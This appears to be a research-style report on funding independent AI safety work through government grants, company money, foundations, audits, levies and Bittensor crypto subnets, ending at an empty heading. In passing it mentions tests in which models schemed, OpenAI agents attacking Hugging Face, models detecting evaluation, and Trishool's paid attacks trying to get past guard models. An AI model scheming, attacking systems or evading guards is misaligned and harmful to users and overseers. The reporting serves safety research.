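If the group sold tests on the market, British subsidy law would treat it as an enterprise, even if it were a charity. An enterprise can normally receive only £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years, which would pay for about seven weeks of the group's work. A company could apply for investment from the fund's private backers instead.

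A £1 million grant over 12 months would pay for four or five of the group's ten staff. It would cover all eligible costs, including some rent and administration, but not staff training, lobbying or long-term equipment. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, after checking that the group has done the work and paid for it. The group would claim for January by the middle of February and might be paid in the middle of March. By then it would have spent two and a half months' worth of the grant, about $280,000, which it would need to find elsewhere. UK AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly. If the group spent the same £1 million in six months, it would need to find $560,000. DSIT may pay one instalment early, but only in exceptional circumstances.

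Public money can be fairly quick to win. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks from deadline to decision, less than half the time SFF took in 2026. For an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI planned to take about ten weeks at most from first application to decision.

Renewal is a bigger problem. When UK AISI announced the first winners in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. By August it was telling applicants on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. If the group's 12-month grant had started in December 2025, it would run out at the end of November 2026. Money from a new round that opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace planned for the first would arrive around mid-July, seven and a half months later. The group would have to find roughly $840,000 to keep the same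 staff until then, or let them go and hire again. Universities can cope with such gaps more easily because they can move people to teaching or other grants.

### What happens when governments change course

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and not to work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and asked it to do more to help industry and to examine foreign models.

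The British institute's change of name seems to have done little harm to grants for technical work, though a group working on bias would have had more reason to worry. In 2024, under its old name, the institute announced a programme on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on society and its institutions. Computer Weekly described it at the time as a way to broaden the institute's remit. The programme survived, and Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project began five months after the change of name.

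Technical safety work still gets government funding in the United States because it is now treated as a matter of national security. Interpretability and control are two of the three topics in AI Forge, which takes its priorities from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This may help researchers whose work is useful to the military, but it is less helpful to foreign groups or groups whose findings matter most to consumers.

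NSF is the clearest example of how changing priorities can put government funding at risk. In spring 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. The White House then proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but that would not have helped a laboratory that had stopped hiring while it waited. NSF has since adopted official vocabulary too. Its AI research page is now titled *Super Intelligence* and describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research".

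These cases suggest that the research topic matters more than the organisation's name. Research on security and reliability has had support from governments of different parties in both countries, while support for work on AI's social effects has depended more on who was in office. But the record covers less than three years, and a safety group could become unpopular just by publishing something that embarrasses a minister.

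Legislators can reduce the risk that a government funder will be closed early. When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, it barred ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years, though this doesn't guarantee that any one programme will last. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, which saves the agency some paperwork but makes its choices harder for outsiders to check.

### Are pools with company money independent?

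OpenAI's $7.5 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also contribute, along with several governments and charities. The other companies' shares are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies supply a quarter of the money or well over half.

OpenAI says its grant does not influence selection and only increases the number of vetted projects that can be funded. The dates support this for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the institute had collected and reviewed the proposals. Anthropic and AWS, however, were already backers when applications opened.

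The published rules give companies more discretion than OpenAI's statement suggests. An independent panel assesses the full proposals, but each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Partners may also sign separate agreements with the projects they pay for. The fund may therefore work more like a shared list of good proposals from which each backer can choose than a single pool of money.

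Suppose the example group and a team of mathematicians both pass the panel, and the group wants to test a model made by one of the backers. DSIT could still fund the group, even if the company objected. But if DSIT had already spent its share, the remaining money would come from partners, and the company could fund the mathematicians instead, without formally vetoing the group. There is no evidence that this happened, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest during assessment. It could remove most of the doubt by publishing which backer paid for which project and by barring companies from scoring work on their own products.

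The conflict of interest is small for the theoretical projects that make up much of the first round, because OpenAI gains nothing obvious from one answer rather than another to a question in computational complexity theory. But it would have a lot at stake in a public test of its next model, and the pool's record on theory is weak evidence of how the pool would treat one.

AI Forge doesn't promise the same independence from AI companies. Companies will belong to the forum that chooses and manages the projects, and DARPA tells them that membership will raise their "national security credibility" and give them access to the country's best university talent. Their involvement may produce useful joint research, since they know which problems they can't solve. But a university that wanted to publish a damaging comparison of the members' models would do better to seek funding elsewhere.

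### The five questions for a British grant

DSIT or the group can end the standard agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks, compared with three months in DSIT's general terms. If DSIT finds a serious breach, it can also demand back money the group has already spent. The grounds include unsatisfactory progress, an employee who brings the department into disrepute, and money from another funder whose activities might damage the department's reputation.

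The group proposes the research, with help from its sponsor. Once the grant is signed, DSIT may change the work or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice, but the group may not change the work. DSIT can also refuse to let another funder contribute to the project. Monthly reviews should reveal disagreements early, but the reviews take up researchers' time. Auditors can ask to see the accounts for up to seven years after the grant ends.

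The standard agreement does not generally require officials to approve papers, and the grant can pay for publishing results. The group must keep the government's confidential information secret, and confidential information is defined to include what either side develops during the project. The group should still be able to publish its own results, because it owns them. It is less clear whether it can publish results produced jointly with its sponsor at UK AISI, so the group should settle this in writing before work starts. Projects with private backers may face other limits, which UK AISI leaves to be decided case by case.

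A reassuring result helps ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain, while an alarming one may help UK AISI justify its budget. Both have to answer to Parliament, whereas a private donor answers to no equivalent body. The group is allowed to use the grant to give evidence to parliamentary committees, but not to lobby.

UK AISI recommends projects of six to 24 months across the fund. A two-year grant at the usual maximum of £1 million would cover about 22% of the example group's costs. That would help a group with other funders and cash reserves, but a group with neither could win the grant and run out of money before the first payment.

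## Taking money from AI companies as gifts, fees or levies

AI companies can fund safety research through gifts, fees for services or levies required by law. A company that makes a gift decides whether to give, how much and to whom. If the law makes it buy an audit, it may still choose the auditor. Under a levy, it has to pay and somebody else decides how to spend the money. Levy money would be safest for a group with an unwelcome finding to publish, but levies on AI companies for safety research are still only proposals, so most groups that want the companies' money have to take it as a gift or a fee for now.

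### Gifts of money and computing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists, including Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund. The fund totals over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Spread over the three years since, that is about $3.3 million a year, barely more than the example group would spend on its own.

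The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first, and the Frontier Model Forum described it as "administered independently". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages grants for research on their models. The companies don't seem to have sought this control, but the Forum could have looked for another outside administrator.

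The winners it has announced since then are fairly reassuring. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, to share more than $5 million. Apollo won money for a monitor that detects scheming, and the University of Illinois for measuring the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. Either project could embarrass the fund's backers. However, outsiders can't see which proposals were rejected, or why. The awards averaged about $455,000, enough to fund eight weeks of the example group's work. The announcement came about a year after the call for proposals.

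Companies often give computing instead of cash. In October 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, promised British researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider community working on the safety and security of AI agents. The rest will go to Imperial College London, an Oxford-led laboratory that studies how AI systems learn and adapt, and a UCL-led laboratory that explores new designs for them. Both laboratories work partly on building better AI. Researchers will get the computing through British firms that rent out NVIDIA's chips, so the donation may also help NVIDIA's customers.

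Donated computing is usually worth less to the recipient than its stated value. Suppose the example group spends $300,000 a year on computing and receives $500,000 in credits. It saves $300,000 in cash, which it can spend on salaries, but it can use the other $200,000 in credits only for more computing. The gift may also cost the company far less than $500,000 if the company values the credits at retail prices or if the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

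Credits can also tie research to the donor's product. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing AI models further, to people studying the safety of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* asked only for a one-page summary and some basic details, and promised a review within a week of the deadline. But the example group couldn't use Tinker for most of its work, which is testing closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

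Suppliers to the frontier AI companies give money too. Mercor provides experts who help train and evaluate AI models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor launched a $5 million safety fund in September, equal to 0.7% of that round. According to Manifund, the fund pays for researchers' hours, the cost of querying models and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and start-ups that sell AI training data, and so compete with Mercor, can't apply.

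The example group would qualify. Its findings might help Mercor, because companies that worry about their models buy more evaluation. But Mercor's customers include the companies whose failures the group publishes, and angering one of them could cost Mercor more than the whole fund.

Some companies give alongside other funders. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others in a 2026 call for research on the safety of systems of many AI agents. The funders offered up to $10 million in total, with awards of up to $1 million each. As with the Alignment Project, joint funding helps only if the other funders can support a project that the company dislikes.

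A company can also promise in advance not to interfere with the findings. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results. These terms protect the research this gift funds, but OpenAI can still choose not to give again.

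### Fortunes in company shares

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at year's end. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation began the year with only about $14 million on hand and OpenAI didn't finish its restructuring until October. The Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here.

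OpenAI's nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018 but only $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists two safety grants in that total: $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people.

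The Foundation has since become much more active. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a timetable, and in March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year for a wider set of causes. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short Chinese report on the same tax filing.

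It is much less clear how much of this is for AI safety research. AI resilience covers the safety of models, defence against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November Manifund had found no list of recipients for the $130 million or more in resilience grants that the Foundation was preparing in June, and no way for a safety group to apply. Yet in October OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed all 163 recipients of a separate $50 million for local services, arts and journalism. Some of the resilience agreements may not have been signed yet. Until the Foundation publishes a list, outsiders cannot check whether the money goes to people who test OpenAI's models, people who build defences that OpenAI can praise, or both.

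Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged, as individuals, to give away much of their money. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), is 80% of their "equity holdings", which excludes anything else they own. An estimate from early 2026 gave each founder just over 1.8% of the company and valued the seven pledges at $37.8 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's November listing, the same holdings would make the pledges worth about $150 billion, though the real figure is probably lower because new investors have diluted the founders' stakes since the estimate. Anthropic's description of the pledge doesn't specify a date or a cause.

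Employees have pledged shares too. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme under which the company matches their pledges.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a company fund in October. If shareholders approve, the fund will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic had not yet announced the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

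Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. If the early estimate of the founders' holdings is right, their pledges account for about 10 percentage points of this and the new fund for 5, which leaves about 5 for the staff programme.

The fund may do little for outside safety research. Anthropic will wholly own it, so it won't have the independence a separate charity could have. Anthropic's main example of a use for the money is helping workers displaced by AI. The company also mentioned large donations to nonprofits, but said it does safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. The example group would do better to approach individual founders and employees, who can choose their own causes.

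### Will these donors pay for criticism?

Donors with large shareholdings in an AI company have an incentive not to fund research that could lower its value, even if they plan to give everything away. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gives the example group $3 million, and the group finds a flaw that takes 1% off OpenAI's value. The Foundation's stake falls by $1.67 billion, more than 500 times the grant. Even a director who cared only about good causes might wonder whether the finding was worth losing $1.67 billion that could have gone to medical research.

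One test is unlikely to cause a fall of 1%, and finding a flaw early may save the company from a much larger loss later. A foundation set up to make AI benefit humanity should also value the finding for its own sake. So the incentive is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, but it always pushes in the same direction, and the staff who choose the grants will know about it.

The OpenAI Foundation is also closely tied to OpenAI. Its board governs the company, Bret Taylor chairs both, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind them. The company sent the subpoenas, not the Foundation, but a small group with no lawyer might still worry about them when deciding how to word a report.

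Some evidence points the other way. Apollo received company money through the AI Safety Fund after publishing tests in which models from several of the fund's backers schemed. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood was in a strong position to do so because, as TNW reports, it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Although the investigators needed OpenAI to grant them access, OpenAI couldn't cut their pay.

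That separation could weaken if Coefficient's future money comes from people who got rich on AI shares, and TNW expects that much of it will. Astralis has tried to prevent this by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It had still raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a funder can apparently raise substantial sums under such a rule, at least while other rich donors are interested.

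The companies and their donors have paid for research into what can go wrong with AI models in general. A better test of their independence would be a large, renewed grant to a group that had already embarrassed the donor's own company. If the Foundation's missing list of grants were available, it would be a good place to look for such a grant.

### Selling tests and advice

An AI company might pay the example group a fee of $500,000 to test an unreleased model for three weeks. Six of these jobs a year would cover the group's $3 million budget. Losing an offended client would cost the group a sixth of its income if six companies bought one job each, but half if two companies bought three each. The group would struggle to replace a lost client because there are perhaps ten possible clients in the world.

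Evaluators differ in what they accept from AI companies. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it accepts free access and computing credits. Apollo's and Gray Swan's customers include developers whose models they test. Epoch AI accepts some commissions from AI companies alongside its grants.

METR's policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the credits still have a cash value, and an evaluator with a fast-growing computing budget would miss them. The policy also works only for groups with donors who will cover salaries. Paid evaluators can reasonably argue that a company should pay to have its own product checked. If METR spends $1 million of donated money on testing a model, it has in effect given $1 million of free work to one of the richest companies in the world.

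Consulting can also pay for research that no client ordered. If each member of the example group could bring in $500,000 a year, six people working for clients would cover the costs of all ten, and the other four could study whatever they liked. Clients could include banks and insurers as well as AI companies. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts would want to know about flaws, as would an insurer. But the consultants will be busiest when the research is most interesting, because both follow the release of a new model. A group in that position tends to move its researchers to client work and keep them there longer than planned.

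### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's experience with FrontierMath shows how a fee can damage trust in good work. Epoch released the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept the problems private so AI companies couldn't train on the answers. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

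In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was keeping some solutions back as a check. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that not telling the contributors was a mistake. The contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell them.

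Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician believed that the score was genuine. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. There were innocent explanations for the lower score. OpenAI had probably used more computing power, the public model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But readers who had just learned about the funding had an obvious reason to suspect misconduct.

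Epoch's late disclosure that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath did more harm than the funding itself. If Epoch had said so from the start, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and everyone else could have been suitably cautious about scores OpenAI reported on a benchmark it owned. Instead, Epoch had to defend its honesty as well as its methods. Such benchmarks are expensive, and few donors were offering to pay for one in 2024, so a rule against all company money might have prevented FrontierMath from being built.

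### Audits that companies have to buy

In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives agreed on a framework for outside auditors to assess the risks of AI models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. The framework is voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits starting in 2028.

A legal duty to commission audits gives auditors steady demand, because companies can't skip an audit to avoid bad news. But a company that can choose its auditor can still avoid a strict one. If an audit costs $2 million a year and a satisfied client usually stays for five years, an auditor who fails the client in the first year may lose $8 million in later fees. The auditor also knows that some rivals may be willing to audit less thoroughly to win the business.

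Financial auditing has long had this problem and still works tolerably well, partly because auditors face lawsuits and professional bans if they approve false accounts. AI auditing doesn't yet have agreed standards that a court could use to find an auditor negligent. Until it does, who chooses and pays the auditor will matter even more.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

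The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested an alternative at 473 factories over two years, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

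The new system made several changes at once. It assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them all the same fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to cover proper measurements. Other teams then repeated the readings at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The same auditing firms reported more honestly under the new system than under the old, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

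The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the state regulator could close them.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from the central pool and how much from the random assignment or the repeat checks, so a government that copied only the pool might get a much smaller effect. The 80% figure also reflects how bad the old system was. Some factories had paid so little that their auditors could hardly have taken the measurements. There is no sign that AI evaluators are nearly as dishonest.

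AI audits would also be harder to check than chimney readings, which a second team can roughly reproduce with the same kind of probe. If one team fails to get a model to help with a cyberattack, a more skilful team might succeed the next day, even if both report honestly. The company also controls what auditors can access, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult too, because perhaps ten companies would share a small number of qualified auditors. Those auditors would keep meeting the same companies and might hope for consulting work or jobs from them.

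Auditors probably also report more honestly on AI companies when the company can't reward them for passing it. Despite these differences, AI regulators could still copy parts of the design by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a pool, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests with the same access. The regulators would also need the power to act on a bad result, as Gujarat's regulator had.

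### Levies, windfalls and taxes on use

A levy could fund such a pool. AI companies usually describe their sales as an annual run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. A levy of 0.1% on a run rate of $47 billion would raise $47 million a year, enough for 15 groups like the example group or 23 audits at $2 million each. That is more than four times what the AI Safety Fund's backers have announced for the fund's entire life. If the company passed the whole levy on to its customers, a $20 monthly bill would rise by two cents.

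Britain has already replaced gifts with a levy in the gambling industry. Companies used to decide for themselves how much to donate to research, education and treatment for gambling harm. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1%, depending on the type of business, mostly on what they keep from customers' bets. A fifth of the money is for research, and a public funding body distributes that share, so researchers don't have to ask the companies for it.

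Somebody would still have to choose the projects funded by a levy for AI safety. If officials chose them, applicants would face the same changing priorities and slow payments as with other government money. If companies sat on the board, the levy might resemble the AI Safety Fund with a larger budget. Revenue could also fall quickly. If the run rate halved, the $47 million would become $23.5 million, and a pool with no reserve would have to drop half its projects.

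*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a windfall commitment, a binding promise to share any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company pays 1% of any profits above 0.1% of the world's total output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at profits of about $120 billion a year. A company that made $200 billion would owe 1% of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. Signing is voluntary, and companies may find it easier to promise money they don't expect to have. But the money is meant to benefit humanity in general, so safety researchers would have to compete with other causes for it. They might also need it most in the years before any company's profits are large enough to trigger payments.

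Governments could instead tax the use of AI models. This is often called a "token tax", after the small units of text that models process. A funding proposal on Manifund describes it as a surcharge added each time a customer pays to run a model. Its main argument is that the tax would be hard to dodge because governments could check payments against records of computing use. The proposal contrasts this with corporation tax, citing a European Commission estimate that digital companies pay an effective rate of 9.5%, compared with 23.2% for traditional firms.

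The idea has attracted some politicians. Tom Steyer included it in his platform for governor of California, and the British MP Anneliese Dodds wrote to express interest in the research. But the proposal lists basic unanswered questions, including whether the audits would work and what legal challenges would follow. The funding request is about $40,000 for a first policy memo, and $420,000 for a full year's programme with two founders.

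A tax at the point of sale would miss firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, because they buy nothing that the government can tax. Unlike a levy, the proposed tax is meant to replace the income tax that governments will lose if AI takes people's jobs. Safety research would get a share only if legislators set one aside, which finance ministries generally dislike.

### The five questions for company money

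The table lists the arrangements by how much choice they leave the company, from most to least. The last column covers a levy or a tax on use with a share set aside for research. A windfall commitment would work much the same way once a company had signed it and made enough money.

| Question | Gift | Grant from a donor with AI shares | Fee for a test | Audit required by law | Levy or tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
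| Who can end the money? | The company, once the award runs out | The donor, once the grant runs out | The client, by hiring someone else | The client can change auditors but must hire one | Legislators |
| Who picks the work? | The company or its administrator sets the topics | The donor, from proposals or by invitation | The client | The law sets the scope, and the auditor designs the tests | Whoever runs the pool |
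| Who controls publication? | Usually the group, within the award's terms | Usually the group, within the grant's terms | Whoever the contract names | The law, or the client where the law is silent | The group, if the pool's rules say so |
| Who gains from a given finding? | The company, if it is reassuring | The donor, if it raises the share price | The client, if it helps the model's release | The client, and an auditor who hopes for renewal | The companies gain from good news but can't reward it |
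| How long does the money last? | One to five years | One to three years per grant, perhaps decades in all | Weeks or months | As long as the law stands | As long as the law stands, but the amount varies with revenue |

The example group could combine several of these arrangements, but the weakest may undo the protection the others provide. If a pool paid the group to audit OpenAI and OpenAI also hired it for $1 million of consulting, the group would again have a reason to please OpenAI. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The law followed the collapse of Enron, whose auditor earned more from advising the company than from checking its accounts.

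## Paying for research with crypto tokens

The Bittensor network already pays people in crypto tokens for work on AI alignment, without a donor, investor or official having to choose them. Crypto tokens are tradable digital units recorded on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). In another design, people who hold a project's tokens vote on how to spend a shared treasury. Researchers on ageing have received money this way, but for AI safety research this design is still mostly a proposal.

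### Who ends up paying

Researchers can't pay their rent in newly created crypto tokens, so somebody has to buy the tokens. Some buyers want to use the network's services, and many hope to sell later at a higher price.

Existing holders also pay, though less visibly. Suppose a network has 1 million crypto tokens worth $100 each and creates 100,000 more to pay researchers. If all the tokens together are still worth $100 million, the price falls to about $91. The researchers receive tokens worth about $9.1 million, and the earlier holders lose the same amount. The price may hold up if buyers think the research makes the network more valuable.

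*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) compares this income to seigniorage, the profit a government makes by issuing money. It puts the price of TAO, Bittensor's main crypto token, at about $345 in March 2026, which made the whole supply worth $3.4 billion. The network creates about 3,600 TAO a day, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. That is 1.3 million a year, worth roughly $450 million at the March price and equal to nearly 12% of the 11.2 million already issued. Someone who owned 1% of all TAO and earned none of the new supply would own about 0.9% a year later.

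Newly created crypto tokens are called emission. Bittensor halved its emission of TAO in December 2025, and at the present rate it will halve it again around the start of 2030. After each halving, the token's price must double to keep the dollar value of emission the same.

### How Bittensor divides the money

Bittensor has room for 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating images or running models for customers. An owner opens each subnet and writes its rules, miners submit work, and validators score it. Each subnet pays these participants in its own crypto token, called alpha. They can swap alpha for TAO in the subnet's pool of the two tokens, then sell the TAO for dollars.

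The network first divides the new TAO among the subnets' pools. A subnet's share depends mainly on the average recent price of its alpha, so traders largely decide how much support each subnet gets. A "gate" then reduces the shares, cutting smaller ones by a larger fraction. A subnet at the gate's midpoint, normally the 32nd-highest share, keeps half of its share. A subnet with twice the midpoint share keeps 89%, and one with half the midpoint share keeps 11%. The network then scales up the remaining shares so that it still hands out all the new TAO.

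The network also penalizes subnets that withhold miners' pay. If validators direct half of that pay to the owner's account, where the network blocks it, the subnet's weight in the division also halves. An alignment subnet would therefore lose funding if it received mostly poor work one week and refused to pay for it.

Each subnet pays out its accumulated alpha about every 72 minutes. By default, 18% goes to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and their supporters. Bittensor's *Running a subnet* says owners can now change this split once a week, taking up to 33% for themselves as long as miners get at least 33%.

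Validators' scores determine how much each miner gets. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the crypto tokens it and its supporters have locked up. In an example from Bittensor, three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and want to give the first miner 60%, 20% and 10% of the reward, respectively. An average weighted by stake would give the miner 33.5%. Bittensor instead reduces any higher score to 20%, the highest score that at least half of the stake supports. After rescaling, the miner gets 26%.

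This stops a single large validator from inflating a friend's rewards. It can't correct a mistake shared by the validators who hold most of the stake, and a validator who notices such a mistake may earn less for scoring differently from the others.

### What the owner of a subnet would earn

Suppose the example group opened a subnet whose emission was worth $4 million a year. A young subnet pays out about 2.6 million alpha a year, so each would be worth about $1.52. As the owner, the group would receive 18%, or 473,000 alpha. These would be worth $720,000, enough to pay two of its ten staff. If the price of alpha halved, the group would still receive 473,000, but they would be worth $360,000, enough to pay one.

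The loss might grow, because a lower price also reduces the subnet's share of new TAO. A subnet whose price fell from twice the gate's midpoint to the midpoint would lose about 72% of that TAO if other subnets' prices held steady. Less new TAO would reach the pool where the group sells its alpha. The group might also get less than the quoted price if it sold a lot of alpha at once.

The group would need emission worth $16.7 million a year to cover its whole $3 million budget from an 18% share. The other $13.7 million would go to miners and validators, which is good value only if their work is useful. A donor could fund the same ten researchers directly for $3 million, less than a fifth as much.

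Opening the subnet would cost at least 1,000 TAO ($345,000 at the March price), which is six weeks of the group's budget. The payment goes into the subnet's pool and isn't refundable. Once all 128 places are full, each new subnet replaces the one with the lowest-priced alpha, although a subnet can't be replaced during its first six months or so. The group would therefore have to keep persuading traders to buy its alpha, which has little to do with testing AI models.

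The rules also change often. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide emission among subnets. Bittensor then began using prices. According to Bittensor's *Emission* (2026), the network switched in November 2025 to a formula based on how much TAO people moved into and out of each subnet, and returned to prices in June 2026. The July 2026 edition of Bittensor's documentation mentions neither the gate nor the owner's power to set the split, so both are newer. A team that began a two-year research plan in January 2025 would have had to cope with all these changes.

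### Whether good work earned more

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the largest study of Bittensor's payments, found that they depended heavily on wealth. It analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets, or accounts, across 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets together held most of the stake, enough to control the scoring.

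Lui and Sun also calculated correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Correlation with rewards | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The performance result in the miners' row is discouraging, since miners do the actual work. But the study measured performance by how much validators agreed about a miner, which isn't the same as the quality of the miner's work. Rewards could also increase stake, as well as the reverse, because a miner who earns a lot and leaves the earnings locked up ends up with a large stake. One person can own several wallets, so wallet counts are only a rough guide to how many people hold power.

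The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor introduced subnets' own crypto tokens, so the present system could be better or worse. Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, which may have an interest in unflattering results about Bittensor. They found that older and larger subnets were less concentrated. They propose capping how much of each wallet's stake counts, though a rich holder could try to get round the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets.

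### Trishool

Trishool, on subnet 23, belongs to Astroware, a Delaware company that builds guard models, which screen what people ask an AI system to do.

In an early version of Trishool's code, miners wrote short instructions for Petri, an automated auditor that questions AI models to see how they behave. Petri tested five models, one of them misaligned. A miner scored 1 if the audit identified that model and 0 if it didn't. Astroware knew the right answer, so the test was easy to mark, which is rare in alignment research. But it was also easy to pass by luck. If 200 miners guessed at random, about 40 would score 1. Skill at finding planted faults also may not carry over to faults that nobody knows about.

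Validators ran these audits themselves, but they fetched the final reward weights from Astroware's platform. Bittensor's *Code of Conduct* tells owners not to make validators depend on the owner's infrastructure for scoring. Central scoring made miners' pay depend on one company's servers, though it may be sensible for a young system that has to catch cheats.

Trishool then moved on to attacks on guard models. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a recent model in Astroware's Halo series, describes seven-day cycles. For four days, anyone in the pool of attackers can try to trick an AI agent that has guards on its inputs and outputs. An attack now has to get past both guards to succeed. Developers spend the other three days retraining the guards on the successful attacks.

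This suits payment by token emission much better, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack got through. Someone still has to decide whether what got through was harmful.

The first model trained on miners' attacks improved only slightly on its starting point. Astroware reports an average F1 score of 0.8654 for *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, compared with 0.8576 for the model it was built on. F1 combines how many harmful requests a guard model catches with how often its alarms are correct. Nearly four-fifths of the gain came from one of the seven benchmarks. Astroware ran the tests itself. It also trained the model on its own synthetic data, so the miners' attacks may account for only part of the gain.

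The model is free to download, and its page showed 13 downloads in a month. *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment*, an article on the crypto trade site TAO Daily, reports one customer, Chutes. Chutes is another Bittensor subnet, so even if the report is right, it is weak evidence of demand outside the network.

### Aurelius

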